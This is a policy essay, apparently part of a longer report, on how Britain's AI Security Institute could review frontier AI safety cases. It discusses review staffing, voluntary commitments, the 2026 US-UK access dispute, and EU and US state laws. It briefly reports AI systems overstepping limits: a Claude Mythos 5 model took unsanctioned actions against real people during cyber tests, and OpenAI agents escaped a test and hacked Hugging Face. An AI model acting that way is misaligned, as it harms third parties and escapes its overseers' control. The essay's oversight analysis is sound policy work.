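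Some of these failures are easy to guard against. AISI should count the unresolved items in every safety case and put the number on the first page of its opinion. Reviewers should sign only for the pages they have read. They should also speak to the engineers who ran the tests, since managers at a handover meeting may not know what the engineers left unfinished.

### Who should do the review

Government staff can read intelligence and do not work for the developer. They are hard to recruit, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute (AISI) with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. AISI says its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience helps them see where a developer might have cut corners, but AISI should not let them review their former employers' safety cases for a couple of years.

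Contractors can supply rare skills quickly, for example in industrial control systems, but they may also want work from the developers they review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes similar trade-offs for internal audits at companies. Giving auditors more technical access improves the audit but increases the security risk, and using outside auditors raises fewer doubts about independence but exposes more information. AISI could hire contractors for single questions and show them only the pages they need.

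Independent evaluators such as METR can work inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. They would at least examine how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models are aligned. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The auditors promised under the White House accord might do some of this too. But the developer usually decides whom to admit and on what terms, so AISI should treat the findings as evidence and still write its own opinion. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

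AISI does not appear to have published how many of its technical staff could review a safety case. METR's work at Anthropic, which took 2.5 people 11 weeks (27.5 person-weeks), gives a rough idea of the effort. Doing that much work in a 30-day review would take six or seven people. If eight developers each submitted three safety cases a year, the 24 reviews would take 660 person-weeks, or about 15 people working 44 weeks each. A normal review should take less work, because METR was also carrying out its own study. But AISI would have to find these reviewers among the staff who test models, and several developers might release models in the same month.

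Small teams also take longer. METR began its official review of the first sabotage report on 20 August 2025 and published it ten weeks later, on 28 October. It published its review of the February 2026 report nine weeks after receiving the supporting material. With 30 days, AISI would do better to examine two or three critical claims properly than to skim all of them.

### What kind of reply to give

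AISI could send private comments, publish an opinion or recommend whether to release the model. Private comments are the quickest, and developers will be most open if they expect nothing else. But customers learn nothing from them, and a developer can ignore them without consequence. A published opinion puts some pressure on the developer and lets other experts criticise AISI's reasoning, but AISI might soften it to keep the developer's goodwill.

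Detailed private comments with a short published opinion are a better reply for now than a recommendation on release. A recommendation would be easiest for a board to use, but to give one, AISI would have to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. Goemans and colleagues leave this out of their template because it depends on values as well as evidence. Parliament has not given AISI a mandate to make that judgement. If AISI finds evidence of imminent serious harm, it should warn the developer and ministers plainly, whatever form its replies usually take.

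People can still mistake a reviewer's comments for approval. In nuclear power, a regulator's acceptance of a safety case leads to a licence, so readers may assume that AI works the same way. If a launch comes soon after a review, it looks as if the reviewer allowed it. Companies can also quote selectively. METR agreed that risks were low and expressed doubt about the early warning threshold in the same sentence, and an advertisement could quote only the agreement.

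"AISI has reviewed the safety case and has no further questions" would be a bad reply, because most people would read it as clearance. For the cyber example, AISI could write:

> AISI read version 2 of the safety case and reran 19 of the 50 cyber tests. It did not examine the sections on biological weapons. The safety case does not show that the model is too weak to give serious help with cyberattacks, because the model did much better in AISI's tests than in the developer's. AISI does not know whether the model is safe enough to release. The developer alone decides whether to release it. This letter is not an approval, and it applies only to the version of the model that AISI tested.

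Favourable replies need even more care, since developers will want to publish them. AISI should avoid words such as "satisfied" and "cleared". It could write that it found no critical problem in the parts it examined, and name the parts it did not examine in the same sentence, so that nobody can easily quote the finding without its limits. The memorandum could also require developers to publish the whole letter if they mention the review in public.

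## Whether developers and governments keep voluntary arrangements

Everything proposed so far depends on developers continuing to send documents that no law requires. No government appears to have run a voluntary scheme for frontier safety cases long enough to have a record, so the evidence must come from similar promises. Companies have kept the easy promises fairly well but have been inconsistent about the harder ones. In the autumn of 2026, pressure from the White House also interrupted British access to new models, although neither AISI nor the developers had asked to end it.

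### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

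The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 42.5%. (The individual scores in the paper put the July average closer to 71%, which leaves the gap about the same.) Both groups had at least fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They suspect that the promises suited the July group's businesses better. That group includes most of the developers a government would want safety cases from, so its 69% average is probably more relevant here than the overall 52%.

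Scores varied even more between promises than between the two groups of signers:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got the points automatically, but the seven that do still averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks |
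| Sharing non-public information with government (one indicator) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point |

The last row is the closest to submitting a safety case. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point because they had signed memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute, so the point shows that they had an agreement but not how much they shared under it. By contrast, all sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum to exchange information, because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Companies were evidently much more willing to join a body than to give officials confidential information.

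Google and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements with CAISI, so by the same standard at least four of the sixteen companies would now earn the point for sharing with government.

### What public documents miss

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights well and sensibly not disclose how. Google, for example, earned only one of the three points for protecting weights, probably because it publishes little about its security rather than because it does little to guard against theft. Companies may also lack permission to reveal what they have told a government.

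The scores can also overstate how well companies are doing. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The scores also can't establish whether the commitments changed anything, because that depends on what the companies would have done without them. Every company reports what its models can do, for example, but it might have done so anyway because customers want to know. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signer publish a report after six months explaining what it did for each commitment, which would at least make the question easier to answer.

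*MIT Technology Review* got a similar result by asking the companies directly. On the first anniversary of the commitments, it wrote to the seven original signers, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found evidence of more testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing. The agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that sharing was weak, although both relied on what companies chose to disclose.

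In a scheme for safety cases, the published submission dates proposed earlier would spare outsiders most of this detective work.

### The Seoul promises

In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. This promise was easier to check because it specified a document and a deadline. METR, which keeps a list of these frameworks, counted twelve in 2025, ten from the sixteen original signers and two from companies that joined later. Ten out of sixteen is a mediocre record for such a flexible promise, but far better than the two out of sixteen for sharing information with government.

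One of the ten, xAI, met the deadline with a draft. It promised a final version within three months but published it in August 2025, about three months late. A safety case scheme with only one deadline could easily have the same problem, since a developer that submits an unfinished document on time can say it has met its commitment.

Signers also promised to be open about how they apply their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking this promise. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish the model's safety information until weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing this information after a release, so both sides had a reasonable argument.

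By 2026, checking whether companies followed their frameworks was harder than checking whether they had published them, because it took specialists and the company's cooperation. In its November review of Anthropic, described earlier, METR needed confidential evidence even to raise the possibility that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

### How Britain lost access to new models

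The most important arrangement for a British scheme is AISI's early access to new models, which depends on goodwill. It worked for almost three years before running into problems in September 2026.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company had never bypassed AISI before. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to give foreign partners access "as quickly as possible". AISI still tested another developer's model that same week, OpenAI's new Astra. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

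On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took this to mean that AISI would not get to test the models released that week. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

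Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a respectable reason, because a government will want to fix its own software first if a new model is good at finding flaws. But a senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American officials had already finished with it.

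It is also unclear from the September reports whether the same request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it does, and Anthropic's decision to restrict the model to American organisations makes this plausible. However, the request became public only three weeks after the model's release.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Butcher credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the reversal also covers Google DeepMind. American developers could now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *The Straits Times*, but they were not obliged to.

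### When a third party wants the arrangement to stop

Neither AISI nor the companies appear to have wanted this interruption. During it, the Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". Anthropic said it wanted to widen access, and OpenAI had just let AISI test Astra. Neither company explained itself when reporters asked about the request, so outsiders can't be sure what they preferred in private. Still, pressure from Washington is a better explanation than two rival companies changing their minds at once.

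Anthropic had particular reason to comply because it had already faced American export controls in June. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A developer in that position is unlikely to risk its next release to keep a non-binding promise to a foreign government.

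The early-warning clause proposed for the memorandum would only have given ministers more time to object. A conversation between governments apparently restored access, so Britain needs a specific understanding with the United States as well as with the companies. The two governments' earlier general pledge to advance the partnership between their testing institutes did not prevent the request.

The understanding could cover the order of review. If American officials and AISI each take 30 days, the developer waits 60 days when AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish, but only 30 when both start on the same day. The United States might reasonably insist on a head start for models that are very good at hacking. A ten-day head start would make the total 40 days, which a developer is much more likely to accept than 60.

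The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. An interruption that long would outlast a 30-day review, so AISI might not read a safety case until after the public had the model. The White House's request concerned models, so a developer could perhaps have kept sending documents, but a cautious company would probably have held those back too.

### The independence of the American reviewer

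The National Cyber Director, whose office made the request about AISI, also helps run the American testing centre, CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that the commerce secretary had invited him and the White House science adviser about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

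Two former government officials were the source of the November report that CAISI's staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics fear that political staff could change or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

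There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the centre has stopped publishing reports. Congress began asking why in August. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the accord that six companies signed in September.

Britain has had a smaller problem of this kind. In a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the MP Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford does not run AISI, but developers that compete with Anthropic will want to know that nobody who holds a public role while working for a rival can see their documents.

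### Why the weakest safety cases may not arrive

A simple model helps to explain which developers will submit safety cases when nobody can make them. A developer submits if

B + pS > C + qL

The left side lists the reasons to submit. B is the direct benefit, such as useful comments from AISI and some trust from customers. S is the damage to the developer's reputation if people see it break its promise, and p is the chance that they see it. The right side lists the reasons not to submit. C is the cost of preparing the document, L is the loss if it leaks, and q is the chance of a leak.

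Suppose B = 2, p = 0.1, S = 10, C = 1, q = 0.02 and L = 100, which are invented values in arbitrary units. The left side is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 and the right side is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3, so the developer is indifferent between submitting and not submitting. If the government halves the chance of a leak to 1%, for example by leaving the most sensitive pages at the developer's office, the right side falls to 2 and the developer submits.

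So far the quality of the safety case makes no difference. Suppose that a damaging finding by the reviewer lowers the developer's payoff by 5, because the developer has to delay a release or explain itself to its board. A developer that cut corners is more likely to face this loss. The table uses the lower risk of a leak and compares five developers that differ only in how likely the reviewer is to find something damaging.

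| Developer | Chance of a damaging finding | Expected cost of the finding | Total cost of submitting | Reasons to submit | Submits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 10% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 15% | 0.75 | 2.75 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 40% | 2 | 4 | 3 | No |
| E | 60% | 3 | 5 | 3 | No |

The government receives safety cases from three of the five developers. These three have an average 10% chance of a serious problem, while the average across all five is 26%. An official who judged the industry by the cases the government received would think it much safer than it is, and the two developers that most needed a review would not get one.

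Improving security further does not help much. Even if leaks became impossible, the total cost would be 3 for D and 4 for E, so D would be undecided and E would still not submit. Making failures to submit visible works better, because once p rises above 0.3, the left side exceeds 5 and all five developers submit. This is the main argument for publishing submission dates and having AISI confirm them. Under the vague Seoul clause on sharing details with governments, p is close to zero.

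The model leaves out a good deal. Real companies don't know these numbers. Besides submitting in full or refusing, they can submit a bland document that omits whatever might cause trouble, which lowers the chance of a damaging finding but removes most of the value of the review. The damage to a developer's reputation also depends on what other developers do. If three default in the same month, each will probably get less blame than one would alone.

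The British interruption adds another loss to count, the punishment a developer can expect from a third party. Newspapers reported Anthropic's failure to submit Mythos 5.1 within about a week, so people certainly saw it. That makes p = 1, and the left side is 12. If a developer would lose 20 by defying the White House, even developer A does not submit, and a small gain in security or publicity would not change that.

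### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have tried self-regulation for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Later that decade the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to accept. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that did little to implement the codes.

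Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

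They also found that companies with worse pollution records were more likely to be members. The model can explain this because Responsible Care exposed its members to very little outside scrutiny. Joining improved a company's image, which helped companies with a bad image most, so B was high for them and the expected loss from a damaging finding was close to zero. The model predicts that careless companies will join a scheme with so little scrutiny and avoid one with more.

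A long list of signers is weak evidence that a voluntary scheme for frontier AI is working. Every developer could sign a general promise to share safety information, and a government could still receive no frank safety case from the ones it worries about. If a scheme makes real demands, officials should expect some companies to refuse, and should note which ones.

King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required factories to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish, and a government that receives safety cases only from volunteers will have the same difficulty judging its own scheme.

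The comparison is limited because the American chemical industry had many more companies than frontier AI does, and a small producer could do nothing for years without anyone noticing. Journalists and officials can keep track of each frontier AI developer because there are fewer than ten.

### What voluntary schemes do well

Despite this record, a voluntary scheme has advantages over waiting for a law, most obviously speed. AISI could begin testing unreleased models soon after the government set it up, because it needed only the companies' agreement. A law would have had to define a frontier model first, and the definition might have been out of date by the time Parliament voted. But voluntary access can also end quickly, and this access disappeared within days when the White House objected.

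Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies in several countries follow one approach despite different legal systems, and try different ways of meeting the same goal. Companies can also have aims other than reducing their legal risk, which should make their safety cases franker.

Some evidence suggests that voluntary cooperation can produce candour. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported a cyber test, involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in which AI agents acted against real people. AISI had set the model a capture-the-flag exercise in a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI published an independent report.

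No law required Anthropic to let AISI test the model without its safeguards, or to publish a study of why it misbehaved. AISI was also frank that its own decision to allow internet access had contributed to the harm. But by October the incident had been public for eleven weeks, so Anthropic had less to lose by discussing it than by admitting something nobody knew. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model four weeks after AISI's first report, but pressure from Washington explains that better than the report does. The joint publication in October is also some evidence that Anthropic and AISI were still on good terms.

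Buhl and colleagues also argue that governments can learn from a voluntary scheme before they write rules. They can also correct mistakes without amending a statute. Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be precise, suit the particular company's business and allow the public to verify them. For example, it made little sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues found that a later set of White House commitments, on sexual images made without consent, followed some of this advice.

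This argument weakens with time. A government that says it is still learning should be collecting the documents it wants to learn from, but more than three years after the first White House commitments, none of the main promises mentions safety cases. Politicians have also begun to lose patience. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her September letter, Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering "additional statutory requirements".

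## Adding legal duties to a voluntary scheme

A legal duty can bring in developers that a voluntary scheme misses. Of the five invented developers in the earlier example, D and E did not submit because doing so would have left them one and two units worse off, respectively. An expected fine of more than two units would change both decisions. If officials notice four out of five missing safety cases, the actual fine has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 units. But a fine for failing to submit gives developers no reason to be frank, so a nervous developer can meet the duty with a bland safety case.

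### Four duties, from publishing to approval

| Duty | What it adds to a voluntary scheme | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Every covered developer has one, and officials can punish those that ignore it | Officials learn little about any particular system | California |
| Submit documents on request | Officials can reach developers that would not volunteer | Officials must know what to ask for | EU AI Act |
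| Submit before every release | A complete set, including the weak safety cases | More paperwork, more reviewers, more guarded writing | EU Code of Practice, roughly |
| Obtain approval | The power to stop a release | Delay, and the state has to decide how much risk is acceptable | Nuclear power |

Publishing a framework is a small burden because most leading developers already have one. The legal duty matters mainly when a developer breaks its own rules, since a government could then fine it rather than only object.

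A power to request documents suits a government with few reviewers. AISI could ask for the three safety cases it most wanted to read instead of handling 24 a year. However, a developer that has never written a safety case has nothing to hand over, so the law would also have to require developers to write and keep one for each system.

Requiring companies to submit a safety case before every release gives officials a fair picture of the whole industry, but it also gives them a large number of documents from companies that resent writing them. Buhl and colleagues' version has no penalties and gives officials no power over releases, so it would keep some of the candour of a voluntary scheme.

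Requiring approval is a much bigger step than requiring submission. Officials would have to defend each refusal, possibly in court, and would rely on safety cases in the way that Buhl and colleagues warn against. For now, a government should probably go no further than compulsory submission and a separate emergency power to stop a plainly dangerous release.

### The European model report

The European Union comes closest to requiring safety cases. Its AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical system uses 10²⁶ training operations, ten times that threshold.

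The Act says little about what a developer should write down for a particular release. A voluntary Code of Practice fills this in, and its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has each signer write a "model report" for the EU's AI Office. The report contains:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how people are likely to use it
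- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or the reason there are none.

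The requirement to include random samples is useful because a reviewer who reads five of a tester's prompts can often tell whether the tester made a serious attempt, which a table of scores would not show.

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the European market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately send an interim version containing its justification. For a model released on Monday 1 March 2027, the interim report would be due that day and the full report by 22 March. The AI Office may therefore get the evidence three weeks after the public gets the model, whereas the memorandum proposed earlier would give AISI a draft 30 days before release.

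Smaller companies can also give less detail, and a developer can do less work on a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one it has already assessed. Developers can redact information only where national security law requires it. They also have to update the report when something undermines their justification, and in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models.

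The model report contains all four parts of a safety case. The description sets the scope, the developer's criteria for acceptable risk supply the objective, the justification is the argument, and the test results are the evidence. The conditions under which the justification fails resemble the expiry rule in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. But the Code does not require developers to set out their argument in steps or link each claim to its evidence, so a signer could comply by submitting many results and two pages of reasoning. Developers also choose their own criteria, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report or reply to it. Depending on its quality, a model report could therefore amount to a safety case or be closer to a system card. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their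 models.

Other governments could copy the Code's mix of voluntary and legal elements. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the Act binds them either way. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signers get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in another way. Most large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

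The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules apply to models on the European market, so a developer that uses a model only internally may never have to send a report about it.

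### What three American states require

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. For models they release, developers must publish a transparency report with a summary of the risk assessment, and officials get no fuller version.

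The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later tuning, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Developers submit the summaries through a confidential channel that the office must set up, and the California Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's public records law. The channel therefore gives the office information about internal models, which a public commitment tends to miss. But a summary provides much less than a safety case, because the developer does not have to argue that the risk is acceptable and a reader cannot check evidence that the developer left out.

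In California, confidentiality does not stop officials from passing reports of safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The law's rule on redacting published documents is worth borrowing. It requires a developer to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years.

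New York's original RAISE Act would have gone further, letting the state's Attorney General read the unredacted version of a developer's safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, follows California more closely. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the office will set up two reporting channels, one of them for critical safety incidents. The other, as in California, is for summaries of risk from internal use. The office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it might be able to specify what a useful summary contains without a new statute.

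Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the other laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves. SB 315 also sets rules for what auditors can see and what happens to their results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

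| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | Model report | Summaries of risk from internal use | Summaries of risk from internal use | Summaries of risk from internal use |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Timing | By release, or 15 business days later with an interim report | Every three months by default | Law starts January 2027 | Quarterly from January 2028 |
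| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records law | Confidential channel | Confidential reporting channels |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

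The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the state's deadlines for reporting incidents, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the penalties, and Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) gives the start date for quarterly summaries.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million, or 3%. The developer could easily treat the Californian fine as a cost of doing business, although several violations would add up and a lawsuit by the state would be embarrassing. The European fine is large enough to change a decision about a release.

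### Bills in London and Washington

Britain has no law that requires developers to submit safety documents. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. Onwurah's letter to the AI minister in September 2026 suggests that a bill was still not close.

A British statute might also have helped less than its supporters would hope in that month's dispute over access. Lawmakers would probably apply the duty to models offered in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. For models on sale in Britain, a legal duty would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House's request, but also a reason to delay the British launch.

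US Senator Mark Warner tried on 29 September 2026 to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

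Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and its failure is weak evidence of how many senators support it. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and said he wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards that dealt with the patchwork of state laws. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, replied to the case for self-regulation by asking whether companies about to go public would put safety ahead of their share price.

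Warner's bill would have given the government early access to models, but its safety plans sound more like safety frameworks than safety cases. An official who wanted safety cases would still need the bill amended.

Other proposals have also stalled:

- In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
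- By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again overriding state laws, as described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill in September, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley supports compulsory testing before release.

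A federal law that overrides state laws could leave officials with fewer documents than they get now. If Congress cancelled state requirements that developers submit risk summaries, and required them only to publish a framework, developers could stop sending the summaries.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill. They will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

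### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would have five elements: compulsory risk assessments; testing and auditing; independent evaluators working inside developers; a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors; and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

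The first three elements would provide most of what a safety case scheme needs: a document, evidence not produced solely by the developer, and a reviewer with good access. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of these elements.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of its competitors or the public.

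There are good reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives. It already writes risk reports and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it little extra. Writing about an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Fixed costs also weigh more on small companies. If a safety case costs $2 million to write, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 4% for one with $50 million. A revenue threshold like California's removes most of this problem, because every company covered has revenue above $500 million and would pay at most 0.4% of it per safety case.

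Other parts of the plan do not fit the charge well. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues instead that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. A speed limit on using AI to build better AI would also restrict the leading developer most.

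The bill that Anthropic privately showed to congressional offices in the autumn deserves more suspicion than the essay. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). This reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, because officials would have to show that the model was about to cause a disaster. A developer whose safety case had failed could still release its model unless officials could show such a risk.

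Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft turned existing proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that circulating such weak terms as a starting point was a bad sign. Legislators can address the suspicion by taking the useful ideas and setting the thresholds and burden of proof themselves.

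### Changing from voluntary to required submission

A government that starts with a voluntary scheme should plan for the change to a legal duty before it receives its first safety case. Developers will ask what happens to their documents if Parliament later passes a law, and if the government doesn't yet know, their lawyers will have good reason to advise against submitting.

The channel and template should stay the same, because developers will already have exchanged keys with AISI and their staff will know how to split a document by sensitivity. AISI should also accept a European model report as the basis of a safety case, with a short table linking each claim to its evidence. Otherwise developers would have to write two documents about the same model, and the differences between them would confuse reviewers.

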